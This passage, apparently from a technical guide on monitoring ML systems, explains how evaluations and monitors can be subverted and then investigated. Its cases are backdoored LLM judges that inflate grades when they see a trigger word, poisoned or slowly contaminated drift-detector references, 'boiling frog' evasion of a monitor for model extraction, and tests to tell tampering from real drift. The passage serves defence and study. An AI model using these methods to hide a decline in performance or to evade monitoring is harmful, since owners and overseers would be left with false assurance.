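The factory's scorer counts matches between predictions and labels. Chatbot owners often can't do this because a question may have many good answers, so they have another language model, called a *judge*, grade the answers. An attacker who has influenced the judge's training can hide a decline in the chatbot's performance without changing any stored questions or reference answers.

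In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in such judges. They trained the judge on graded examples, some of which contained a trigger and a falsified top grade. They also trained the attacker's chatbot to put the trigger into every answer. The judge then graded the chatbot's answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

The trigger in the main test was the meaningless word "cf", and a tenth of the judge's training examples were poisoned. The effect depended on what the attacker could control:

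| Attacker's access to the judge's training data | Average grade before and after | Answers with the top grade afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can add text but not choose its grade, like someone who plants web pages | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Can also set grades, like a dishonest annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25% |
| Can also choose which examples to poison, like someone who publishes a finished judge | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% |

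The chatbot was poor, with an average grade of about 1.6 from GPT-4o-mini, the researchers' comparison judge. An attacker with full access could raise the grade from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning 1% of the examples, and 81.2% of answers then got the top grade. However, the paper's introduction gives the success rate at 1% poisoning as 76.4%.

Less obvious triggers, such as a particular writing style, also worked when the attacker had more access. A dishonest annotator using a style trigger got the top grade for 85% of answers. Style and sentence-structure triggers had no useful effect when the attacker had the weakest access, so people who can only plant text on the web seem much less dangerous than people who grade examples or distribute judges.

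Owners who tested the judge on ordinary answers might not have noticed the poisoning. In the full-access test with the rare-word trigger, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 42.5% before poisoning and 45% after. Other triggers lowered the agreement, in one case to 25%, so this comparison can sometimes reveal a problem, but a normal result does not show that the judge is unpoisoned.

For a deployed chatbot, the attacker also has to get the trigger into the text the judge reads. Tong and colleagues did this by training the chatbot, but someone who can edit the stored answers could presumably insert the word there, since the judge sees only text. Suppose the owners require an average grade of 4.0 on 500 answers, and the chatbot has declined to 3.5. If each answer with the trigger gets about 4.9, a gain of about 1.4 points, the attacker has to alter 179 answers to reach the required average.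 The *rubric*, the written grading instructions, would be an even more convenient place for the trigger. When the researchers put it there, the judge gave the top grade 67.5% of the time. A single edit to a shared rubric could then raise the grades of all the answers, including those of honest competitors.

An attacker can also train the judge to give the lowest grade to answers that contain a trigger. This would work for a false alarm attack if the trigger appears in the answers of a chatbot that is working well. The chatbot targeted in the tests already had grades of about 1.5, which left little room to lower them, so the tests give little evidence of how far a good chatbot's grade would fall.

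Tong and colleagues found one defence that worked well against the stronger attackers, called *model merging*, in which the owner averages the parameters of two judges that started from the same model. They merged a judge that grades answers with one that picks the better of two answers. Although both were poisoned, merging reduced the average grade in the full-access test from 4.90 to 1.62. No answer received the top grade, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8%. Further training on clean examples reduced the average grade to 2.79, while including five well-graded examples in the judge's instructions reduced it only to 4.65.

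Merging did not help against the weakest attack. The grade stayed at about 2.3, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 55% to 35%. Merging also requires access to the judge's weights, which owners don't have if they rent the judge from a large provider. The tests used judges from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, much weaker than the ones companies use now, so the exact rates may not carry over. Owners can test their own judge by having people grade a random sample of the same answers. A large gap, such as 4.9 from the judge and 1.6 from people, is enough reason to stop relying on the judge's score, even if the owners don't know what the trigger is.

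## Attacks on drift detectors that work without labels

Until labels arrive, the owner of a model cannot score it but can still check whether new inputs resemble old ones. Many drift detectors check only this, so an attacker can make them give a wrong result by changing the stored data that represent normal conditions, without altering the labels or the model's predictions.

Labels come late partly because people have to produce them. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling even 0.01% of web data arriving at more than a million records a day would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. In other cases the correct label does not exist yet, as when a part fails in a customer's machine six months after delivery.

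A detector without labels also misses some drift when nobody has tampered with anything, because it compares only the distribution of the inputs, P(X). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that such a detector cannot detect a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct answers, if the inputs look the same as before. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing how the fraud works while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. In the parts factory, the detector would raise no alarm if a customer tightened a tolerance, because the photographs would look the same as last month's. The classifier would then pass parts that now count as defective.

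### Comparing two windows

Most drift detectors measure how much a window of recent data differs from the reference window, and raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would likely produce.

Suppose the factory counts a photograph as dark when its average brightness is below a fixed level. The reference window has 1,000 photographs, of which 300 are dark. This week's window also has 1,000, of which 400 are dark. A standard test for two proportions calculates

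z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of dark photographs in the two windows, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of photographs, and p the share when both windows are combined. Here p is 0.35, the square root is 0.0213, and z is 4.7. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a million. That probability is the *p-value*. A detector that raises an alarm when the p-value is below 1%, which means a z above 2.58 or below −2.58, would certainly raise one here.

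Real detectors usually compare more than one share. Some compare the whole distribution of each feature separately. Others use a measure such as *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares all the features together. If a measure has no simple formula for its p-value, the software can find the p-value by permutation. It mixes the records of both windows, divides them at random into two new groups, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often the random groups differ as much as the real windows did.

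A detector can also miss changes because of the measure it uses. One that tests each feature separately cannot find a change that affects only the correlation between features. For example, if dark photographs used to show mostly smooth parts and now show mostly rough ones, the detector finds no change as long as the total numbers of dark photographs and rough parts stay the same.

### Altering the reference window

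An attacker who can write to the reference window can move either side of this comparison towards or away from the other. The lighting has really changed in the first row below, while nothing has changed in the second.

| Aim | Dark photographs in the reference and this week | Change to the reference | Swaps for an even chance | Swaps for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the change | 300 and 400 of 1,000 | Replace bright photographs with dark ones | 45 | 80 |
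| Cause a false alarm | 300 and 300 of 1,000 | Replace dark photographs with bright ones | 52 | 85 |

The two chances differ because the number of dark photographs in a new week varies, with a standard error of about 15.

These numbers are similar to the 41 and 60 false labels that changed the verdict on the classifier's score, but this attacker needs to know far less. A labeller hiding a fall in accuracy had to guess which records the classifier got wrong. Here the attacker only has to tell a dark photograph from a bright one, and every photograph can be genuine.

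A larger reference window makes the detector more sensitive to both real drift and tampering. With 10,000 photographs in each window, an attacker has an even chance of causing a false alarm by swapping 166, or 1.7% of the window. The smaller window takes fewer swaps but a larger share, 5.2%.

False alarms are even easier to cause when a detector tests many features. Singh notes that small false positive rates add up when a monitor runs repeatedly over many features. If a detector tested 50 independent features at the 1% level, about 40% of checks would raise at least one alarm without any attack. An attacker who wants to cause another alarm can shift whichever feature is easiest. Hiding real drift is harder in principle because the attacker has to make every drifted feature match the reference data again, but copying recent photographs into the reference data shifts all of those features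 at once.

The harm depends on how the owners respond to an alarm. If they respond only by labelling a sample, a false alarm makes them do some unnecessary labelling. If they label a sample only after an alarm, a concealment attack does more damage, because it also removes their reason to collect the evidence that would expose the decline.

### Drift that the windows average away

A two-window detector misses some drift even when the stored data are intact and the statistical measure is perfect. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, by Fabian Hinder, Valerie Vaquet and Barbara Hammer (2024, extended version 2025), gives the exact condition under which this happens.

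Choose any property that a record may have, such as being dark, and let f(t) be the probability that a record arriving at time t has it. The detector compares pairs of windows, W₁ and W₂. If records arrive at a steady rate and there are so many that chance plays no part, the detector raises no alarm if and only if

(1/|W₁|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₁ = (1/|W₂|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₂

for every pair of windows it compares and every property of the records. |W| is the length of a window. In words, the average of f has to be the same in both windows each time the detector compares them. The stream can change as much as it likes within a window, provided that the averages agree.

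The drift that meets this condition depends on how the detector chooses its reference. In this table, the recent window has length l and monitoring starts at time a:

| Reference | Windows compared | Drift that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | [0, a] and [t, t + l] | After a, f repeats with period l, and its average equals the average over the reference |
| Growing | [0, t] and [t, t + l] | f varies before a, then stays constant at its earlier average |
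| Sliding | [t − l, t] and [t, t + l] | f repeats with period l |

Suppose 30% of photographs used to be dark on every shift. Then a lamp over the line fails, and a foreman moves the remaining lamps so that the day shift has no dark photographs and the night shift has 60%. Each full week's photographs are still 30% dark, so a detector that compares weeks finds no difference, and the classifier's weekly accuracy need not change either. But if the classifier does badly on dark photographs, more of its errors now occur on the night shift, and a customer who receives only parts from that shift gets more defective ones.

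The growing reference has the smallest gap of the three. Any change after monitoring begins shifts the average of the recent window relative to the past, so only drift inside the initial reference can go undetected. All three results assume that the detector runs a new comparison whenever a record arrives. If it runs only at the end of each day, it misses any drift during the day that leaves the daily totals unchanged.

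The researchers construct such a stream by treating the condition as a set of linear equations, one for each pair of windows. A solution gives each record a number v between 0 and 1. They then draw the record from a distribution P with probability v and from another distribution Q otherwise.

They tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 records, with a recent window of 100 records and an initial reference of 100 or 150. For each stream they noted the smallest p-value that an MMD permutation test produced at any point, and they repeated each setting 500 times. Every stream contained drift, so a good detector should give a p-value near zero. These are the ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile for a reference of 100:

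| Pattern in the stream | Fixed | Growing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats throughout | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular in the reference, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Irregular in the reference, then repeating | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed reference missed all three patterns, while the growing and sliding references each missed different ones. An owner who ran a growing and a sliding reference side by side would have caught every pattern in this table, because drift escapes a combination of detectors only if it escapes each of them. Drift escapes a sliding reference only if f repeats, and escapes a growing one only if f becomes constant. A function that does both was constant from the start, so with unlimited data this pair misses no drift. With a few hundred records, the pair can still miss a small change by chance, and running two tests instead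 of one also produces more false alarms.

An attacker would need to know the window lengths. When the researchers lengthened the fixed reference from 100 to 150 records, the p-value for the stream that repeats throughout fell to zero, presumably because the reference then covered one and a half cycles and no longer had the right average. The researchers warn that these hidden patterns may be numerically unstable. They also mention detectors that look for any change inside a single window, which this method cannot fool.

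Owners can use the same mathematics to ignore changes they expect. In a water network, demand rises and falls over the day and the week, and a leak shows up as a change in pressure. The researchers' detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows the weekly pattern cancelled out and it mainly flagged the leak.

In all these experiments the attacker shapes the stream and leaves the stored reference alone. This is difficult, since somebody in the factory would have to control the lighting hour by hour. But the condition concerns only the averages of two windows, so an attacker with write access to the reference can make them equal by editing it. If the share of dark photographs has risen from 30% to 40% and stays there, a single edit to a fixed reference hides the change for as long as the new level lasts. With a sliding reference, the attacker has to hide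 only the transition, because photographs taken after the change soon fill the reference. Combining window schemes helps less against this attacker than against one who shapes the stream, since the schemes usually take their references from the same store.

### False records in the stream

An attacker may also be able to add records to the stream without controlling the rest of it. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied how this affects models that learn continuously. False records added while conditions are stable can imitate drift and make the model adapt to a change that hasn't happened. During real drift, false records that contradict it can slow or block the necessary adaptation. False records can also use up the labelling budget, because a system that asks people to label the most unusual records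 will keep asking about the false ones.

The effect of false records depends on whether they agree with each other. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that scattered false records cause no false drift alarm but make it harder to adapt to real drift. This fits the finding in *Online AutoML* that no drift alarm coincided with a flipped label. False records that agree resemble a new state of the world, so they can cause false alarms as well as block adaptation. An outlier filter won't remove them because each has many similar neighbours.

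The experiments used 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records each, six artificial and six from sources such as network traffic and particle physics. In one set of experiments, the researchers mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 batches of 250 records, each batch forming a coherent false pattern. They paired a decision tree that learns continuously with each of five existing drift detectors and with one of their own.

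With the existing detectors, accuracy often fell close to the level of random guessing when the rate of wrong labels was high, and under the coherent attack it eventually fell below that level. This is a very large effect for a hundred batches, which contain only 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of any of these streams. The effect probably depends on how the system adapts. After an alarm, the system replaces the old classifier with one trained on recent records, which may be mostly the attacker's.

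Their own detector is a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns to compress records and rebuild them. If it rebuilds new records badly, they differ from those it learned from. For each record it calculates

R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

where x and y are the features and the label, and x̃ and ỹ the rebuilt versions. It averages R over a small batch and tests whether the trend has changed from one batch to the next. Two additions protect it while it learns. One reduces the influence of extreme records on each update, and the other switches off input features that look corrupted. The first did more against scattered wrong labels, the second more against coherent false patterns. Without either, the network did only slightly better than the existing detectors.

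The complete version ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, even when only 5% to 30% of records had labels. The size of its lead is hard to judge. The researchers define their main measure, *relative loss of robustness*, as the share of performance that an attack destroys, so lower values should be better, yet the complete version has the highest values in their tables. The accuracy charts are clearer and show no sharp decline for the new detector when 25% of labels are wrong.

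All six detectors use labels, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about monitoring without them. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that malicious records will be a small, intermittent part of the stream, while real drift grows steadily. An attacker who knew of this assumption could steadily increase the share of false records.

### When a stronger attack does worse

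A detector that judges inputs differently from the model can make attacks harder when the attacker has to get past both, as in the malware study by Yang and colleagues. In that study, the detector picks files for an analyst to inspect. The attackers knew a tenth of the training files and used them to build their own copies of the models. In one of the two datasets, they could change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program.

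The study covered two detectors, neither of which needs labels for new files. CADE compresses each file to a few numbers in such a way that files of the same class lie close together. It then compares a new file's distance d from the centre of a class with the median distance m of the training files in that class:

anomaly = |d − m| / (b × m)

where b is a constant. A file counts as unusual if its anomaly score is high for every class. Transcendent, the other detector, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malicious and harmless files. The further it lies on the side of its predicted class, the more typical it looks.

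When the attackers could shift a feature by a quarter of its range, 78% of malicious files fooled the classifier, and when they could shift it by the full range, all of them did. With CADE in place, large alterations could lower the overall success rate, because the altered files ended up well beyond the ordinary harmless ones, in a region with no training examples, and CADE put them on the analyst's list. Transcendent was easier to fool with large alterations, because a file far from the centre of the harmless class can also be far from the boundary and so counts as typical.

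More poison could also make the attack less successful. The owners also retrained the detector on data containing the correctly labelled harmless programs with a hidden trigger described earlier, so these programs became part of its record of what is normal. In one setting, raising their number from 100 to 1,000 increased the share of malicious files that fooled the classifier from 87.1% to 91.3%. But it also raised the average distance between the attackers' files and the harmless centre in CADE from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limited room around the centre. The network has to keep the poisoned files distinct enough to rebuild each one, so it moves files with the trigger further out once the space fills up.

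Owners can't count on this effect. When the attackers designed the trigger on a copy of the classifier instead of a copy of the detector, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. The distance also did not grow in a larger network on this dataset. In a short version of the study, Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers have to choose their methods to suit the detector. An attacker who can test on a similar detector would stop at the dose that works best.

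### Contaminating the reference slowly

Because very slow drift enters a rolling reference without causing an alarm, an attacker can falsify the reference in the same gradual way.

Suppose someone at the factory knows that the lighting will get worse in ten weeks and wants to hide the change. In the first week, they replace 10 bright photographs with dark ones in that week's stored sample of 1,000. They replace 20 in the second week's sample and so on up to 100 in the tenth, for a total of 550. This raises the stored share of dark photographs from 30% to 40%. A detector that compares each week with the one before has about a 2% chance of raising an alarm each week, instead of the usual 1%, so the chance of any alarm in the ten weeks is below one in five. When the real lighting brings the share to 40% the week after, the detector finds no change. A detector that compared each week with a fixed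 sample from before the first week would almost certainly have raised an alarm by the tenth.

Kuppa and Le-Khac describe a similar threat to industrial plants, in which an attacker takes over some of the sensors and slowly shifts their readings so that the system records the false values as normal. They cite a real case in which an intruder reached the control panel of a water treatment plant and tried to change values to dangerous levels. The case shows how an attacker might get in, but it isn't an example of slow contamination because the attempted change was sudden.

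The best measurements come from *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), which studies how a company that sells access to a language model might notice customers who are copying it. These customers collect the model's answers to many questions and train their own model on them, spreading the questions over many accounts so that no single account looks unusual. The monitor has no labels for which accounts are malicious. Each week it looks for a group of accounts whose questions are jointly unusual compared with the previous four weeks of traffic. It sets its alarm threshold from the scores of past weeks so that only 1% of ordinary weeks should cause an alarm.

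Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 questions a week, into real chat logs. When a campaign arrived at full strength, the monitor caught it 95% of the time. When a campaign grew steadily over the eight weeks that the monitor used to set its threshold, the monitor caught it at full strength only 12% of the time, because the campaign had become part of the reference data and raised the threshold. Security researchers call this a *boiling frog* attack. Detection rates in repeated runs of one identical test ranged from 79% to 93%, so the drop to 12% is far too large to be noise.

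Khilar had kept back 17 later weeks, which played no part in the design, for one final test. Gradual growth lowered detection in every version of the monitor, and in two of them to almost nothing:

| Version of the monitor | Caught when sudden | Caught when gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Selects accounts that deviate in the same direction | 98% | 32% |
| Compares broad and narrow concentration of topics, threshold from eight weeks | 79% | 32% |
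| The same comparison, threshold from all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Scores several suspicious groups and keeps the highest score | 89% | 0% |

A longer history did not protect the detector. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so contaminated periods can determine the threshold once they make up more than 1% of the history. One contaminated week in a 31-week history makes up about 3%.

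The campaign accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test, far more than they would at a large company, so the exact rates won't hold there. But the mechanism should apply to any monitor that learns what is normal from recent data. Comparing the stored records with a protected copy would show no differences, because the campaign consists of real traffic that the company recorded accurately.

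Outsiders can also cause false alarms in such a monitor. Khilar simulated harmless customers working through a public set of school mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, and one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for a real campaign. Someone could waste the reviewers' time by doing the same.

### Frozen or updated references

Freezing the reference at a time when the data were clean can help detect slow contamination. When Khilar used a reference from early weeks, detection of gradual campaigns rose from 12% to only 44%, and the false alarm rate was 5.2% instead of the intended 1%.

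Fixed settings become less reliable over time because ordinary behaviour changes. In the weeks Khilar used for development, thresholds set once on early weeks raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign. In a separate test that allowed 5% false alarms, fixed thresholds produced 18.8% in groups of 100 accounts, while thresholds updated every week produced 5.0%. In groups of 500 accounts, weekly updates reduced false alarms from 56.2% to 24.7%, which was still above the 5% limit.

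The final test on 17 later weeks did not include a frozen reference, so we don't know how one would have performed. It would probably have performed poorly, because a reference from the development weeks would not have described the later users well. Khilar measured how strongly ordinary users move together, on a scale where 1 means no more than chance, and the figure was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

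Updating the reference only after a trusted inspection is a compromise between a frozen and a rolling reference, but in *ConfGuard*, the study of falsified engine readings, it helped only when inspections were frequent. A detector can also keep both references. If they begin to disagree, something has changed slowly, and a person can find out what. Khilar's test, which tracked the growing gap between the two, caught only 3% of gradual campaigns. The study still advises companies to keep frozen copies beside the rolling ones and to audit how the thresholds move, but nobody measured how well such an audit by people would work.

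The factory's choice depends on how much its normal conditions vary. In a windowless hall with constant lighting, a frozen reference may stay valid for a year, and the owners lose little by using it. If daylight reaches the line, the same reference would cause false alarms every winter. Comparing this November with last November would avoid many of these while keeping the past few weeks out of the reference, but the factory would need a full year of photographs taken before any tampering began.

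## Finding out whether a verdict can be trusted

When the parts classifier fails a check, it may really have become worse, something in the data path may have broken, somebody may have tampered with the checking data, or the sample may have been unlucky. Retraining helps in the first case but rarely in the others. Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

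A broken data path is probably the most common of the four. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology firms. Data faults were the main kind of failure and came up in six of the discussions. An investigator can therefore expect a fault more often than an attack, but the same steps test for both.

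### What to do before retraining

The factory first compares the checking data in use with the *sealed copy*, which nobody who can edit the working files can edit. A program can compare the images, labels, stored release score, threshold and sampling script in minutes. A difference doesn't prove an attack, because somebody may have corrected a label for a good reason. The factory sets the changed files aside for any later inquiry and scores the classifier on the sealed data. If the classifier gets 1,880 records right again, the alarm was false. Comparing the two copies can't reveal labels that were already false when they arrived, which are the main risk with a monitoring sample.

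The factory then reruns the released model on the release data and checks that it gives the same answer on every record. Comparing only the totals could miss changes that cancel out. Any difference points to the model file or its software, so the rerun should use the machines that handle live cases. One bug that Anthropic traced in 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so a test on an engineer's own machine could easily have missed it.

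Old data can also help locate a fault in the pipeline. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes an example in which a company suddenly sends 22% more special offers to customers who seem likely to leave. The engineers find no holiday that would explain the increase, and they trace the drop in recorded customer activity to one table. When they rerun the calculation on a copy of the data from before a software update, the numbers return to normal, so the update was at fault.

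Next, people who had no part in the original labelling relabel a random sample, and they should see neither the old label nor the classifier's answer. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion made people clearly more likely to choose that class on some datasets, but had little or no effect on one set of street scenes. The inspectors should examine the physical part where they can, because an altered image can have a correct label.

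Replacing the inspectors with an AI model is risky. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) audited ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an image classifier had misclassified. A person who labelled a sample without seeing the existing labels estimated that 10% of those labels were wrong. Two AI models put the figure at 4% and missed most of the errors.

The fourth step is to score the classifier on recent records from another source. The quality department could take 500 parts from the line, photograph them with its own camera and measure them by hand. The standard error for 500 records is about 1.1 points, so a fall from 94% to 89% would be easy to detect. Guo notes that all models scored lower on new test images that researchers collected by ImageNet's original procedure. The factory should therefore score the classifier on a set from the quality department at release, as a baseline for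 later scores.

A different set of tests can also reveal a decline that the usual set misses. In spring 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction that limited the length of its coding assistant's answers and found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

Finally, the factory looks at what happened to the parts after the classifier sorted them, such as the number that customers returned. This evidence arrives last, but someone who can only edit the test files would find it hard to falsify.

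### Reading the results together

| | Real drift | Pipeline fault | False alarm attack | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sealed copy** | No differences | Usually no differences | Differences, unless the data were false on arrival | No differences |
| **Released model on release data** | Same answers | Different answers if the fault is in the model's software | Same answers on the sealed data | Same answers |
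| **Blind relabelling** | Most scored errors are real | Labels fit the parts, but images may be damaged or mixed up | Many scored errors are false labels | Most scored errors are real |
| **Second source** | Score has fallen | Normal, if these records bypass the fault | Normal | Normal |
| **Outcomes in use** | Worse, after a delay | Worse, if the fault affects live inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged |

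An attacker who fills the monitoring sample with genuine but difficult parts is easy to mistake for an unlucky draw, because in both cases the labels are correct and the second source gives a normal score. Somebody without access to the sampling script should then draw a fresh sample. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a failed check on 2,000 records, but it could plausibly explain one on 200 records or an alarm from some drift detectors. Singh ran several detectors on data without drift. One, which trains a classifier to tell old records from new, raised a false alarm on an average of 3 days out of 30 with daily batches of 50 records, and on 0.4 days out of 30 with batches of 200.

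Comparing customer groups can distinguish an internal fault from a change in the world. A holiday or a sales campaign usually affects some groups much more than others. One team in the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues saw its predictions shift for every customer group at once, although with different symptoms. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the data.

More than one explanation can be true at once. An engineer who finds 41 false labels should correct them and score the classifier again before ending the investigation, because someone may have tampered with the labels and the model may also have drifted.

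### How many records to relabel

If k of N labels are false, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With the 41 false labels from the false alarm attack, N = 2,000 and n = 145, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.9795¹⁴⁵ ≈ 0.95. The true chance is 96%, because the inspectors never draw the same record twice. At five minutes per record, they need about 12 hours and find three false labels on average.

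A sample of this size can show that something is wrong, but it isn't large enough to determine whether the classifier is above or below the threshold. The estimated effect of the false labels on the score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. To reduce that to half a point, the inspectors would have to relabel about 570 records.

If a single group set off the alarm, the sample for relabelling should come from that group. For example, ten false labels among one machine's 100 records are enough to produce a convincing drop in measured performance, and relabelling 25 of those records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample from all 2,000 records would need to include about 500 to have the same chance.

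Inspectors make mistakes too. If they are wrong about 2% of parts, they will dispute about three correct labels in a sample of 145. The attack would put about the same number of wrong labels in the sample, so a second inspector should examine every disagreement.

### Label errors that nobody planted

Even well-known test sets contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag labels that were implausible given a trained model's predictions, then showed flagged items to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

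| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup messages | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
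| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, and the real rates are probably higher because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged. Guo compared ImageNet's original validation labels with the results of two later projects in which people had relabelled the images. Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to one project and 15.7% according to the other. The two projects agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

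The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four object detection datasets. Few objects had been given the wrong class, between 0.1% and 2.6% of the number of original labels. But the original labellers had missed many objects, equal to 8% of the number of original labels in the best dataset and 57% in the worst. Most of the missed objects were small or hard to see, and a model that found one could lose points for it.

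Forty-one false labels are 2% of the factory's set, which is well within this range. A sample of 145 records from an untouched set would contain at least one wrong label more than 99% of the time if the natural error rate were 3.3%, and 77% of the time if it were 1%. Finding one wrong label therefore does not show that the set was tampered with. The factory needs to know its normal error rate, which it can measure by relabelling a sample when it has no reason to suspect tampering.

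### Which way the errors point

An attacker who wants a particular verdict plants wrong labels that all favour the classifier or all count against it. The direction of the label errors is more informative when they favour the classifier.

If careless labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, and the classifier is right on 94% of parts, then 94% of their wrong labels will count against it. Three wrong labels would all count against it 83% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a false alarm attack. If the classifier's accuracy has declined to 89%, only 11% of careless errors would favour it. Three wrong labels would all favour it in about one of every 750 such samples, so that result is strong evidence of a concealment attack.

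The assumption behind these numbers can fail because models learn the habits of the people who labelled their training data. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones. In Guo's data, the standard classifier ResNet-50 disagreed with the existing label on a quarter of ImageNet's images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, the model disagreed with only about 63% of the wrong labels and agreed with the other 37%. If the same 37% applied in the factory, three out of three errors would favour the model about 5% of the time without an attack, and six out of six would do so in about one in 400 samples. Labellers who see the classifier's suggestion while they work could innocently produce the same pattern.

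To test for a false alarm attack, inspectors can draw their sample only from the records scored as errors. Suppose 1% of the factory's labels are naturally wrong. If the classifier's score has fallen to 1,839 correct answers because it got worse, about 19 of its 161 scored errors are label errors. If an attacker has added 41 wrong labels, about 60 are. In a random sample of 50 scored errors, the inspectors would find about six wrong labels in the first case and 19 in the second.

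Some wrong labels would turn up among the scored errors of any model. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and looked at the images that all of them got "wrong". In 61% of those cases, the label was wrong. Finding some bad labels among the scored errors is therefore no reason to dismiss an alarm, and correcting only those labels biases the score upward. For example, a classifier might score 1,820 on a set with 40 wrong labels, of which 25 lower its score and 15 raise it. Correcting all 40 gives a failing score of 1,830, but correcting only the 25 among the scored errors gives a passing score of 1,845.

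### Testing for data faults before labels arrive

Relabelling may be impossible when correct answers take months to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that estimates current performance from old labelled records and tries to distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline. The paper gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening falls. If people really are listening less, more of them will leave. But if the software has failed to match some users with their listening records and filled in zeros, the model receives similar numbers even though those users' behaviour hasn't changed.

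Existing methods usually assume one of these causes. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which suits a real change in the population. *Optimal transport* pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old record's label, which suits a recording fault. The new method combines the two ideas.

1. It takes old records with known labels and damages them as the pipeline's logs show that current records are being damaged. If 60% of ages are now missing, it deletes ages at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does.
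2. It reweights these records to match the current population, using only data that the fault has not affected.
3. It runs the model on the result and scores the answers against the old labels.
4. It repeats the test with one fault repaired. The difference in score is the estimated gain from that repair.

The researchers tested this on twelve public datasets that differ by region or a similar factor, and on records of music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. They introduced missing and out-of-date values and changed how some values were converted, for example by making a payment code stand for a different payment method. The table shows the average error of each accuracy estimate, in percentage points. The taxi model predicts durations, so accuracy doesn't apply to it.

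| Data and fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve datasets, missing values | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Twelve datasets, changed conversions | 3.32 | 2.42 | 5.88 | 1.62 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
| Subscriptions, out-of-date values | 12.58 | 4.96 | 6.40 | 3.82 |
| Subscriptions, changed conversions | 13.51 | 3.90 | 6.35 | 3.27 |
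| Loans, missing values | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| Loans, changed conversions | 8.63 | 2.80 | 2.05 | 1.44 |

The combined method was best throughout this table, but assuming no change was more accurate for the F1 score on loans with missing values. In a twelve-week demonstration with five faults, the method identified the most valuable repair in week 9 but missed a sharp decline in week 8 that the faults had not caused. Errors of 1.4 to 3.8 points are too large to settle whether a classifier with a normal score of 94% has fallen below 92%. The method is more useful for deciding what to repair first.

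Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults and did not test the method against attackers. In the main tests, they assumed that the engineers had identified each fault correctly. The estimates were less accurate when four faults occurred together and the engineers knew of only some of them. The study did not cover false labels, so the method can't expose the label attacks described here. It also relies on the old labels being correct, so an attacker who altered them would falsify the estimate.

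### Returned parts and other records of use

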